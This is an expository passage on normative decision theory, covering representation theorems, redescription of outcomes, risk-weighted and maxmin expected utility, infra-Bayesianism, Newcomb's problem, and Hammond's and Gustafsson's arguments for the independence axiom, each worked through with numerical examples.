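The holidaymaker who was indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has already done the calibration. Her utilities are 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. Suppose a travel agent offers her two lotteries:

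| | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam | After replacing Bangkok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | 0% | 80% | 20% | 60% Cardiff, 40% Amsterdam |
| Lottery M | 50% | 20% | 30% | 65% Cardiff, 35% Amsterdam |

In L, the 80 per cent chance of Bangkok becomes a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and a further 20 per cent chance of Amsterdam. In M, the 20 per cent chance of Bangkok becomes a further 15 per cent chance of Cardiff and a further 5 per cent chance of Amsterdam. The total chance of Cardiff is then 60 per cent in L and 65 per cent in M, so she must prefer M. These totals are the lotteries' expected utilities, 0.60 and 0.65.

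The ratios between differences in utility are the same on every scale that fits her preferences. For example, the difference in utility between Amsterdam and Bangkok is always three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff.

The independence axiom makes the scoring rule an average. According to a forum post, *On The Independence Axiom*, an agent who satisfies only the other three axioms can still rank lotteries by some numerical function, but that function need not be linear in the probabilities.

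### From representation to norm

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a claim about representation. The holidaymaker may prefer M without ever having thought of the number 0.65.

Other formulas describe her preferences equally well. The squares of the expected utilities, 0.36 and 0.4225, put L and M in the same order, and squaring never changes the order of two lotteries on this scale. So her preferences alone don't show that she maximises expected utility rather than its square. Buchak cites a more troubling example from Lyle Zynda, in which an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The agent does not maximise expected utility relative to those beliefs, but has the same preferences as someone who does maximise expected utility. Bradley concludes that a representation theorem can persuade only people who already share some assumptions about how beliefs and desires combine.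 A critic could accept every axiom and still deny that the resulting numbers measure anyone's beliefs.

The norm of maximising expected utility needs its own argument. An old one is that the average payoff of a gamble approaches its expected value when an agent takes it many times. Buchak reports that this argument has fallen out of favour, and it has little force for someone who will face a choice only once. Most theorists now defend the axioms instead, either as plausible in themselves or because people who break them do badly over a series of choices.

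Richard Pettigrew offers a different argument, which Thoma summarises. If utility covers everything an agent cares about, she should be guided by her best estimate of each option's utility. Her best estimate is the expectation, because for any other weighted sum, some expectation would be closer to the truth whatever happened. This gives realists a reason to maximise that does not depend on the axioms. But Pettigrew assumes that only the estimate matters, and someone who also cares how widely the possible results are spread has no reason to accept that.

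### When states depend on acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Three later frameworks start from less information, and they treat dependence between acts and states differently.

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | How states may depend on acts | Probabilities | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | lotteries | the framework has no states | given in advance | fixed apart from zero and unit |
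| Savage | acts that assign an outcome to every state | they may not | derived, unique | fixed apart from zero and unit |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | propositions, including acts | through conditional probabilities | derived, not unique | less tightly fixed |
| Joyce | propositions, by preference and by likelihood | through whichever supposition rule the theorist supplies | derived, unique | fixed apart from zero and unit |

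Savage's theorem (1954) derives probabilities and utilities together from preferences between acts. We can find out whether someone thinks rain more likely than snow by offering her a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it snows. If she is consistent across all such choices and obeys Savage's other axioms, exactly one probability function fits her preferences. The most important of these axioms is the sure-thing principle, which requires her preference between two acts to depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. It plays much the same role as the independence axiom.

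The method requires states that do not depend on the act. Bradley gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance, with "good health" and "poor health" as the states. Insured people may take less care of themselves, so these states may depend on the decision to buy. To meet the requirement, the person deciding would have to replace them with all the genetic, environmental and other factors that link buying insurance to falling ill, which few people could list.

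Bradley takes Savage to require that states be both causally and probabilistically independent of acts. In Newcomb's problem, the states could be the possible forecasts or whether the forecast is right, but neither choice meets both requirements. Buchak classes Savage's theory as in effect a causal theory, but it is one only if the theorist chooses states that are causally independent of the act. Savage's theorem alone does not settle whether to take one box or two.

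Savage also requires the agent to have preferences about acts that no one could perform, because for every outcome there must be an act that produces it in every state. One such act makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. When Robert Aumann objected, Savage replied that such acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry" and need not be available. Bradley thinks Savage underestimated the problem. The agent could be dead while her life insurance pays out, but no act could produce that outcome in a state in which she is alive.

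The uniqueness of the probabilities also depends on Savage's assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Without it, we could halve an agent's probability for rain relative to dry weather, double the utility of everything that happens in the rain, and get the same ranking of acts.

Richard Jeffrey (1965) removed the sharp distinction between acts, states and outcomes. In his theory all of them are propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. The central one is averaging: if A and B can't both be true, then "A or B" must be no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. Jeffrey values an act as EDT does, by conditioning on it:

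U(A) = P(S₁ given A)·U(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ given A)·U(A and Sₙ)

The health-insurance table no longer needs fixing, because "good health" can have one probability given that she buys insurance and another given that she does not. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that on this formula an act's expected utility is the same as its utility, meaning how desirable it is that she performs it. The answer is also the same however finely she divides up the states. But the formula requires her to assign probabilities to her own acts, which some philosophers think a deliberating agent cannot do.

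In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, we can also infer less about an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two possibilities, with utilities of 1 and −1, so their expected utility is 0. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, with utilities of 2/3 and −2, give the same ranking and the same expected utility. We get the second set from the first by multiplying each probability by 1 + u/2, where u is the original utility, and dividing each utility by the same number. If we convert all her other attitudes in this way, and nothing she considers has a utility of −2 or less, her preferences stay the same, so we can't tell from them whether she is 50 or 75 per cent confident of the better possibility.

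Joyce (1999) solved this problem by adding a second ranking. His agent ranks propositions by likelihood as well as by preference, and axioms on both rankings together yield a unique probability function. He also left the supposition rule open, so his theorem fits both evidential and causal decision theory, and both one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can appeal to it.

### Can an agent fail to maximise?

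The economist Mark Machina described an apparent counterexample in 1989. A mother has one treat, which she can give to her son or her daughter. She is indifferent between these outcomes, but would rather toss a coin than hand the treat to either child. If each outcome has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. An average can't be higher than the highest value being averaged, so no utilities for these two outcomes fit her preferences.

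The natural reply is that she cares about fairness as well as about who gets the treat, and the description of the outcomes omitted fairness. Suppose "a child gets the treat through a fair toss" has a utility of 1.2, and "a child gets the treat because I picked that child" has a utility of 1. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.2, compared with 1 for picking a child, so her preference for the toss is consistent with maximising expected utility.

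Even under this plausible redescription, completeness requires her to have preferences involving the outcome "my daughter gets the treat through a fair toss" for certain. No one could offer her that, because a toss that her daughter is certain to win isn't fair. No choice can reveal preferences of this kind, which John Broome calls impractical.

If a theorist can redescribe outcomes at will and fill in impractical preferences however he likes, he can make anyone's choices fit expected utility maximisation. Buchak discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, which transitivity forbids. The circle disappears if "home when I could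 have gone to Rome" and "home when I could have gone mountaineering" are different outcomes. Maurice's reasons make this distinction sensible, but a theorist can draw the same distinction for someone who has no such reasons. Every choice involves turning something down, so a theorist can always treat an option as a new outcome when the alternatives change.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility maximisation because, he argues, one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way. He thinks philosophers and economists who argue about redescription often mean different things by "utility". Economists who want to derive laws of supply and demand need a utility function defined over material goods. Philosophers want a general account of how to promote goals of any kind,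 so they let utility cover whatever the agent ultimately cares about. On this view, the principle has consequences for behaviour only when combined with a claim about what the agent wants. A realist can accept this. If the mother in fact cares only about who gets the treat, she gains nothing by tossing a coin, even though we can imagine another mother who would.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, are more wary of redescribing outcomes. In an example they take from Amartya Sen, a polite guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but takes the smaller of the remaining two when the largest is missing. This breaks the rule that an option chosen from a set should also be chosen from any subset that contains it. If we redescribe the slices by their rank in size and by what is left for others, the two sets no longer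 have any options in common, so the guest obeys the rule only because it no longer applies to his choices. Baccelli and Mongin argue that a defender of an axiom must eventually either reject the preferences that violate it as irrational or give up the axiom.

Most philosophers who discuss the problem want some limit on redescription. Buchak compares three proposals for when two outcomes count as different:

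- Broome: when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- James Dreier: when the agent actually prefers one to the other.
- Philip Pettit: when they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

The mother passes Broome's test if it is rational to care about a fair procedure, and she passes Pettit's if she does care about it. Dreier's test requires knowing her preferences between the redescribed outcomes, some of which may be impractical.

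Schwarz objects to how Broome's rule treats someone who prefers x to y, and would pay to get x, although rationality requires indifference between them. The rule requires x and y to have the same utility, so by paying she violates the expected utility principle. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that she acts exactly as her desires recommend, but that the desire is irrational. Bradley agrees with Broome that consistency can constrain a person's preferences only if she has to treat some outcomes alike, but denies that rationality must determine which ones, since her own values can do so. A mother committed to treating her children impartially has a reason to be indifferent about which of them wins a fair toss, whether or not rationality requires impartiality of everyone.

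Once there are limits, the principle forbids many preferences. Suppose the mother cares only about which treat a child gets, who gets it, and whether both children had an equal chance. She must then be indifferent between tossing a fair coin and rolling a fair die with three numbers assigned to each child. If she would rather toss a coin for an ice cream than for an apple, she must still prefer the ice cream when either choice carries a one in ten chance that the shop will be shut and neither child will get anything. She also cannot prefer ice cream to an apple, an apple to cake, and cake to ice cream.

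The axioms allow each of these preferences by itself. The holidaymaker, too, can prefer lottery L to lottery M, but not while she is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, unless the lotteries differ in some other way she cares about. She can restore consistency by changing her mind about the lotteries or about Bangkok, and the axioms give her no reason to choose one over the other.

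## Theories that score options differently

Most people make some combinations of choices that violate the axioms of expected utility. Some philosophers and economists think these combinations are reasonable and have proposed other rules for scoring options. Each rule is motivated by a kind of case in which an average seems to leave out something that matters.

### Risk and the Allais gambles

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents it as two choices, one between 1A and 1B and the other between 2A and 2B. A draw from 100 numbered tickets can decide the prizes. The last two columns use utilities of 0, 1 and 1.4 for $0, $1 million and $5 million.

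| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million | 1.03 | 0.9841 |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 2B | $0 | $5 million | $0 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A, which violates the sure-thing principle. Tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble a person takes from a pair. On tickets 1–11, 1A pays the same as 2A, and 1B pays the same as 2B, so anyone who prefers 1A to 1B should also prefer 2A to 2B. With these utilities, someone who maximises expected utility takes the riskier gambles, 1B and 2B. Lowering the utility of $5 million to 1.05 makes 1A better than 1B, but it also makes 2A better than 2B. No utilities for the three prizes produce both popular choices.

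Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) does allow them. An agent who uses it lists the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. She starts with the worst, which she is sure to get at least, and adds each improvement in turn. She weights an improvement by a risk function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(probability of at least uₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

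The risk function never decreases, and it has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. The table uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are less likely:

- 1A: 1
- 1B: 0 + 0.99² × (1 − 0) + 0.1² × (1.4 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.004 = 0.9841
- 2A: 0 + 0.11² × (1 − 0) = 0.0121
- 2B: 0 + 0.1² × (1.4 − 0) = 0.014

Now the sure million beats 1B, and 2B still beats 2A. The result for 1B is a weighted average of its three utilities, but the weights differ from the probabilities. Winning nothing has a weight of about 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and winning $5 million has a weight of 1 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

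Expected utility theory attributes caution about money to the falling value of each extra dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two coffee drinkers to show what this explanation misses. One can't tolerate more than a single cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but would risk going without only for a very good chance of something better. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. To fit their choices, an expected utility theorist has to say that both would get less from the second cup than from the first, which is false of the second drinker. With REU, her utilities for zero, one and two cups can be 0, 1 and 2, and the coin flip has a value of 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, less than the 1 she gets from a certain cup.

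The economist Matthew Rabin found a further problem in 2000. Suppose someone maximises expected utility and would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. Rabin proved that she must then refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. REU doesn't imply this. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally refuses the small bet, because −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, but accepts the large one if the possible gain is more than $3,000.

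A defender of expected utility can reply that the Allais table omits regret. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing 1B gave up a certain million and will regret it, whereas someone who draws it after choosing 2B gave up only an 11 per cent chance of a million. If "nothing, with regret" has its own utility, the popular choices need not break any axiom. With the utilities above, though, that utility would have to be below −3, so the regret would have to matter more than three times as much as the difference between $0 and $1 million. That may be true of some people, but it poorly describes someone who says that she would feel no regret and still wants the guarantee.

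Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson give a version of this reply that does not depend on feelings. They let an agent's desires concern both what happens and what would have happened, so she can think it worse to get nothing when she would otherwise have had a guaranteed million. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) goes further and argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. Buchak disagrees, and the dispute is partly about how far a theorist may redescribe outcomes.

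REU also has its own problem with how outcomes are described. A prize of $1 million is not a complete outcome, since the winner might go on to live well or badly. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, rewrote the Allais gambles with fuller outcomes. With one natural way of filling them in, the version of REU in Buchak's book turned out to be risk-seeking instead of risk-averse. So the calculation above depends on treating the three prizes as final, which Buchak's theory does not really permit because it is about everything an agent cares about.

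### Unknown probabilities and the Ellsberg urn

In the Allais gambles, the agent knows the chance of each prize. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which she doesn't. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. She may bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random, and a winning bet pays $100. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, a bet's expected utility equals its probability of winning.

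| Bet wins on | Possible probabilities of winning | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they maximise expected utility, the first preference means that they think red is more likely than black, and the second means the reverse.

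Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989, fits both preferences. The agent has a set of probability functions instead of one. She calculates each option's expected utility under every function in the set and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the urn case, her set contains every function that gives red a probability of 1/3. She therefore makes the popular choices, as the last column of the table shows.

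The best reply is that she has no reason to treat her ignorance as unfavourable. She knows nothing that favours black over yellow, so she might give each a probability of 1/3. The bets in each pair would then be equally good, and she could choose either. If she would pay even a small sum to bet on the known proportion, she is paying to avoid a risk that, in her own view, is as likely to help her as to hurt her.

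Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin gave an example that makes the opposite view more attractive. Someone may bet on any of three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is far better but not which one. She should presumably be 50 per cent confident that each player will win, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first match. An expected utility theorist can say that she is reacting sensibly to the possibility that someone offering such bets knows more than she does. That explanation would not apply if she could choose which player to back after hearing the odds, and she could make that choice by tossing a coin.

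Considering only the lowest expected utility is very pessimistic, but there are milder rules. One takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. If the highest gets a weight of 1/4, the bet on black is worth 1/6 and the bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/2, so the popular choices are still best. Another rule mixes the lowest expected utility with the expected utility on the agent's best estimate of the probabilities. An agent who uses this rule and whose best estimate of the probability of black is 1/3 will make the popular choices unless she is completely confident in that estimate.

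### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning built on sets of probabilities. An ordinary Bayesian learner divides its confidence among exact hypotheses, with no guarantee of doing well if all of them are false. A single infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability functions, so it can describe one feature of the world exactly and leave the rest open, just as the description of the urn specifies the proportion of red balls but not of black ones. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility.

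Sets of probabilities make it harder to say how an agent should learn. Suppose she holds a bet on "black or yellow" and finds out that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each function in her set in the usual way, the probability of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red from 1/3 to 1. Her worst case is 0 with her own bet and 1/3 with a bet on "red or yellow", so she now prefers the other bet, although she preferred her own before she learned anything.

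Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this reversal by keeping a record of what the agent would have won in the cases she has ruled out. Let x be the probability that a function originally gave to black. It then gave 2/3 − x to yellow, and either bet would have won on yellow. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent keeps 2/3 − x as a constant and adds it to each bet's score:

- Black or yellow: x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3, whatever x is.
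- Red or yellow: 1/3 + (2/3 − x), which is lowest when x = 2/3, at 1/3.

She therefore still prefers her original bet. The drawback is that her score for a bet depends partly on the possibility of drawing a yellow ball, even though she knows nobody drew one.

### Incomplete preferences, undefined expectations and geometric averages

Other theorists reject completeness. Someone might have no preference between a military career and the priesthood without being indifferent between them, because a slightly higher military salary might still leave her without a preference. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to represent such a person with a set of utility functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the functions to members of a committee, each of whom ranks options by expected utility. Under E-admissibility, she may choose an option if at least one member ranks it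 top. Maximality is more permissive and rules out an option only if all the members prefer the same alternative to it. If one of two members ranks the options A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, maximality permits B but E-admissibility does not.

A defender of expected utility can say that this person has a preference but doesn't know what it is. She could then assign probabilities to the possible rankings and maximise expected utility. But someone who has thought for years about the two careers may doubt that she has a hidden preference to be uncertain about. Another reply is that incomplete preferences expose people to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them worse off.

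An option can lack an expected value even when the agent has precise probabilities and utilities. In the Pasadena game, a coin is flipped until it lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, and adding these terms in a different order can give any total. The Altadena game pays one dollar more in every outcome, so it is plainly better, although neither game has an expected value. Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two options by the expected value of the difference between their payoffs in each state, which is one dollar in Altadena's favour. With finitely many states, his rule agrees with expected utility. A theorist who thinks that utilities have an upper limit can reply that no game has payoffs like these in units of utility.

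Scott Garrabrant has argued for geometric averages in some decisions. To take the geometric average of a gamble, we raise each utility to the power of its probability and multiply the results. If all the utilities are positive, this ranks gambles in the same way as the expected logarithm of utility, so anyone who does it maximises expected utility on a different scale. A real departure needs two kinds of average. Consider again the mother who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets a treat. Suppose she takes an ordinary expectation for each child, and then the geometric average of the two, with equal weights:

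- Give the treat to her son: √(1 × 0) = 0
- Toss a coin: √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

This fits her preference without making fairness part of the outcome. But it violates the independence axiom, because she is indifferent between giving the treat to her son and to her daughter, yet prefers a mixture of the two to either one. An expected utility theorist will point out that once the coin has landed, she has the same reason to toss it again, unless she decides to stick to her plan. Unlike expected utility theory, the rule also needs a meaningful zero for each child's utility.

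Most of these rules still use expectations somewhere. A follower of maxmin expected utility computes an expectation for each probability function, and someone with incomplete preferences may compute one for each utility function. An infra-Bayesian adds a constant to hers, and the mother computes one for each child. Allais proposed adjusting expected utility for the spread of the results. REU replaces the expectation with a differently weighted average, which equals the expectation when r(p) = p. An agent could avoid expectations altogether by using maximin, the very cautious sailor's rule of considering only the worst case.

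### Newcomb's problem with other scoring rules

An agent can combine REU with the supposition rule of EDT, CDT or FDT. In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent predictor, utility equal to dollars and r(p) = p², the results are:

| Supposition rule | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT or FDT | 0.99² × $1,000,000 = $980,100 | $1,000 + 0.01² × $1,000,000 = $1,100 |
| CDT | r(p) × $1,000,000 | $1,000 + r(p) × $1,000,000 |

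In the CDT row, p is the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. As with expected utility, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of p and for every ordinary risk function.

With the supposition rule of EDT or FDT, only an extreme attitude to risk would lead her to take both boxes. One box is better as long as r(0.99) − r(0.01) is more than 0.001. With r(p) = p², the difference is 0.98. For risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, a cautious agent would switch to two boxes only if k were above about 687, which would mean preferring $1,000 for certain to a 99 per cent chance of $1 million. An extreme optimist would also switch if she treated a 1 per cent chance of the million as nearly as good as a 99 per cent chance.

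Squaring the probabilities doesn't change how accurate the predictor must be for one-boxing to score higher. If the predictor is right with probability q whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing does so when q² − (1 − q)² is more than 0.001. The left-hand side simplifies to 2q − 1, so q must exceed 50.05 per cent, the same threshold as for expected utility. Both options offer a chance of the same million, and a cautious agent gives less weight to that chance in either case.

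A different scoring rule can completely override the supposition rule. As long as the predictor might be wrong, someone who uses maximin compares a worst case of $0 for one box with $1,000 for two, and takes both boxes whichever supposition rule she accepts. Infra-Bayesians can instead use the scoring rule to replace part of the supposition rule. For a perfect predictor, their hypothesis contains one possible world for each forecast, and in each world they stipulate an infinite reward if the agent doesn't act as forecast. Since the agent looks only at the worst case, these impossible combinations never affect her score. One box is then worth $1,000,000 and two are worth $1,000, even though she doesn't condition on her own choice.

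Scoring matters more to causal decision theorists in other cases. In one, an agent may take either of two boxes or an envelope containing $40, and a good predictor has put $100 in whichever box it expects her not to take. If she follows CDT and gives probability p to the money being in the left-hand box, the boxes are worth $100p and $100(1 − p) to her. At least one is therefore worth $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet people who pick a box usually get nothing. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argued that the rational choice in cases like this is to play it safe. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replies that CDT recommends the gamble only if the agent is neutral about risk. With r(p) = p² and p = 0.5, each box is worth $25, so she takes the envelope. According to Solomon, causal theorists can either accept risk aversion or reject the intuition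 about playing safe as irrational.

### Using a scoring rule to choose how to choose

Arguments over the Allais and Ellsberg cases tend to end with each side trusting its own intuitions. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, look for a test that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. They imagine an agent who must leave instructions for a stockbroker before she knows which decision she will face. They ask whether her theory would recommend leaving instructions that match its own recommendations for each possible decision.

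Suppose she thinks a company has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust. A safe investment pays £1 million in either case. A risky one pays £5 million if the company survives and nothing if it doesn't. With the utilities and risk function from the Allais table, the safe investment is worth 1 and the risky one is worth (10/11)² × 1.4, or about 1.16. So she should take the risk under REU.

Now suppose she has only an 11 per cent chance of getting this choice, and otherwise receives £1 million. If her instruction is "risky", she has a 1 per cent chance of nothing, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and an 89 per cent chance of £1 million. This is gamble 1B, worth 0.9841. If her instruction is "safe", she gets £1 million for certain, which is gamble 1A. Under REU, she should therefore instruct the stockbroker to play safe, although she would take the risk if she faced the choice herself.

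A theory that told her to play safe when she faced the choice would not avoid the problem. Pettigrew and colleagues change the case so that she gets nothing, instead of £1 million, if the choice does not arise. Her instructions then amount to a choice between 2A and 2B, and someone with Allais's preferences will tell the stockbroker to take the risk. Pettigrew and colleagues show that a similar case can be constructed from any violation of the independence axiom.

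Maxmin expected utility has the same problem. In this version of the urn, a winning bet pays £10, and the agent gets an extra £1 for sure if she takes the less popular bet. She still prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". But suppose she is equally likely to face either choice and has to instruct her broker beforehand. If she tells the broker to make the popular choices, her expected payoff is £5 whichever colour comes up. If she gives the opposite instructions, it is £6 whichever colour comes up, so maxmin expected utility must favour those instructions.

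Pettigrew and colleagues prove that instructions to maximise expected utility are always acceptable by expected utility theory's own standard. They conclude that a theory cannot be correct if it forbids people to follow it. E-admissibility and maximality pass this test, since each permits some of the strategies that comply with it. But someone who uses E-admissibility often has to coordinate her choices across decisions, as if she had a single probability function all along, rather than toss a coin whenever the rule permits two options.

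One reply is that REU applies only to ordinary choices, not to instructions, but this is weak because REU's formula uses only probabilities and utilities, and the stockbroker's instructions have both. A more serious reply is that the example depends on very particular odds. To address this, Pettigrew and colleagues tested REU on agents who expect to face one of a wide range of choices between two acts, each with two possible results. They varied the agents' probabilities, the distribution of utilities, and the risk function, using r(p) = pᵏ for values of k from 0.5 to 2 other than 1. In every combination they tried, the agent preferred to follow REU with a slightly different risk function from her own. They have not proved that this happens for all reasonable expectations about future choices.

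Someone who accepts Allais's preferences can also deny that the two pieces of advice conflict. When she writes to the stockbroker, a risky instruction would endanger a million that she is otherwise sure to get. When she faces the investment itself, she has no such guarantee to lose. She cares about guarantees, so she has a reason to treat the two situations differently. This position is consistent, but its drawback is that she would pay to stop herself from making a choice that she will regard as rational when the time comes, even though she will have learned nothing about the company and her desires will not have changed.

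Followers of CDT seem to be in a similar position. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast, they would pay for a pill that turned them into people who take one box. Pettigrew and colleagues do not count this against CDT, because taking the pill causes the predictor to fill the box, whereas instructions to a stockbroker have no effect on the company. Their proof for expected utility likewise assumes that states are independent of acts. It supports expected utility over REU and maxmin in ordinary cases, but it doesn't favour any of the three supposition rules.

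## Choices over time: consistency, information and policies chosen in advance

An investor might tell her stockbroker to play safe but take the risk if she faced the choice herself. She cannot follow both her plan and her later preference. Some theorists think that only people who maximise expected utility can avoid such conflicts. If they are right, this gives an argument for the independence axiom that doesn't rely on intuitions about the Allais gambles.

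### Hammond's argument

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the axiom from assumptions about decision trees. A decision tree diagrams a problem that unfolds in stages. At some branching points the agent chooses, at others chance determines the branch with known probabilities, and each path ends in a consequence. Hammond also allows states with unknown probabilities. A behaviour norm specifies the acceptable moves at every choice point of every tree, and it always permits at least one.

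Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a summary of the argument that the AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote and Hammond called very good. It has five premises:

- **Consequentialism:** if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
- **Consistency:** at any choice point, the agent chooses as she would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
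- **Unrestricted domain:** the norm covers every finite tree that anyone could construct from the consequences in question.
- **Continuity:** a small change in the chances never makes an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable.
- **State-independence:** if the state of the world makes no difference to what the agent receives, it makes no difference to her choice.

The first three premises are enough for independence. Take any options A, B and C and any probability p above zero, and compare two trees:

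1. In the late tree, chance moves first. With probability p the agent gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise she gets C.
2. In the early tree, she chooses at the start between two lotteries. One gives A with probability p and the other gives B with probability p, and both give C otherwise.
3. The two trees make the same lotteries achievable, so by consequentialism she must end up with the same one in each.
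4. By consistency, she chooses between A and B in the late tree as she would if they were the whole problem.
5. She therefore takes A over B exactly when she takes the lottery containing A over the lottery containing B.

A similar construction rules out circular preferences. Maurice, for example, chooses Rome over mountaineering, home over Rome, and mountaineering over home. If all three are available at once, the norm must permit at least one of them. Suppose it permits Rome. If Maurice instead chooses first between mountaineering and waiting, and waiting leaves him a later choice between Rome and home, he would choose home at that later point. He therefore never goes to Rome, although the same three holidays were achievable, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning excludes the other two holidays.

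With the fourth premise, the agent must maximise expected utility. With the fifth, she must also have probabilities for uncertain states, provided that every state offers the same range of consequences and she ranks at least three of those consequences differently.

Since the norm always permits at least one option, Hammond's derived ranking covers every pair of options. Grilo accepts that this does not show that a deliberating agent must be able to compare everything. Someone who cannot compare a military career with the priesthood, and picks one arbitrarily, treats both as acceptable, so they rank as equally good. But the premises do not allow her to accept either career both before and after a small rise in the military salary. The military career would then rank equal to the priesthood with or without the rise, so the two versions of it would rank equal to each other, although she plainly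 prefers the one with the rise.

Whatever she does, the investor also breaks one of the premises. Let A be the risky investment, B the safe one and C a certain million, and suppose she has an 11 per cent chance of facing the choice between A and B. In the early tree she picks the certain million. If she chooses A in the late tree, what she ends up with depends on the shape of the tree, which violates consequentialism. If she chooses B there, she violates consistency, because she would choose A if the two investments were the whole problem.

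Consistency is the more doubtful of these premises because it prevents the agent from taking her past into account. It would require the mother with one treat to toss her coin again after her daughter has won, although the mother would naturally say that she has already been fair.

Hammond answers that anything that ought to affect a decision belongs in the description of its consequences. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), he complains that most critics do not appreciate how adaptable this makes the theory, and names Mark Machina and Edward McClennen among the few exceptions. If the mother's consequences include the fair toss, she has no reason to repeat it. But the premise of unrestricted domain then requires the norm to cover trees that offer an impractical option, a fair toss that her daughter is certain to win. A defender can exclude those trees, but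 the proof needs a wide range of trees. If he instead excludes the toss from the consequences, he needs a separate argument that this kind of fairness should not matter.

### Paying to keep a million dollars

A money-pump argument is meant to show directly what is wrong with violating an axiom. It describes a series of offers that leads an agent who violates it to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew about all the offers in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) constructs one for each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity, for which he thinks he has only something close to a money pump.

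His pump for independence works on the investor. Suppose that she already has $1 million, and that a trader tells her exactly what he is going to do:

1. He offers to go away for $10,000. If she pays, she keeps $990,000 and nothing further happens.
2. If she refuses, he draws one of 100 tickets. On tickets 12–100 he goes away, and she keeps her million.
3. On tickets 1–11 he offers to exchange her million for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million.

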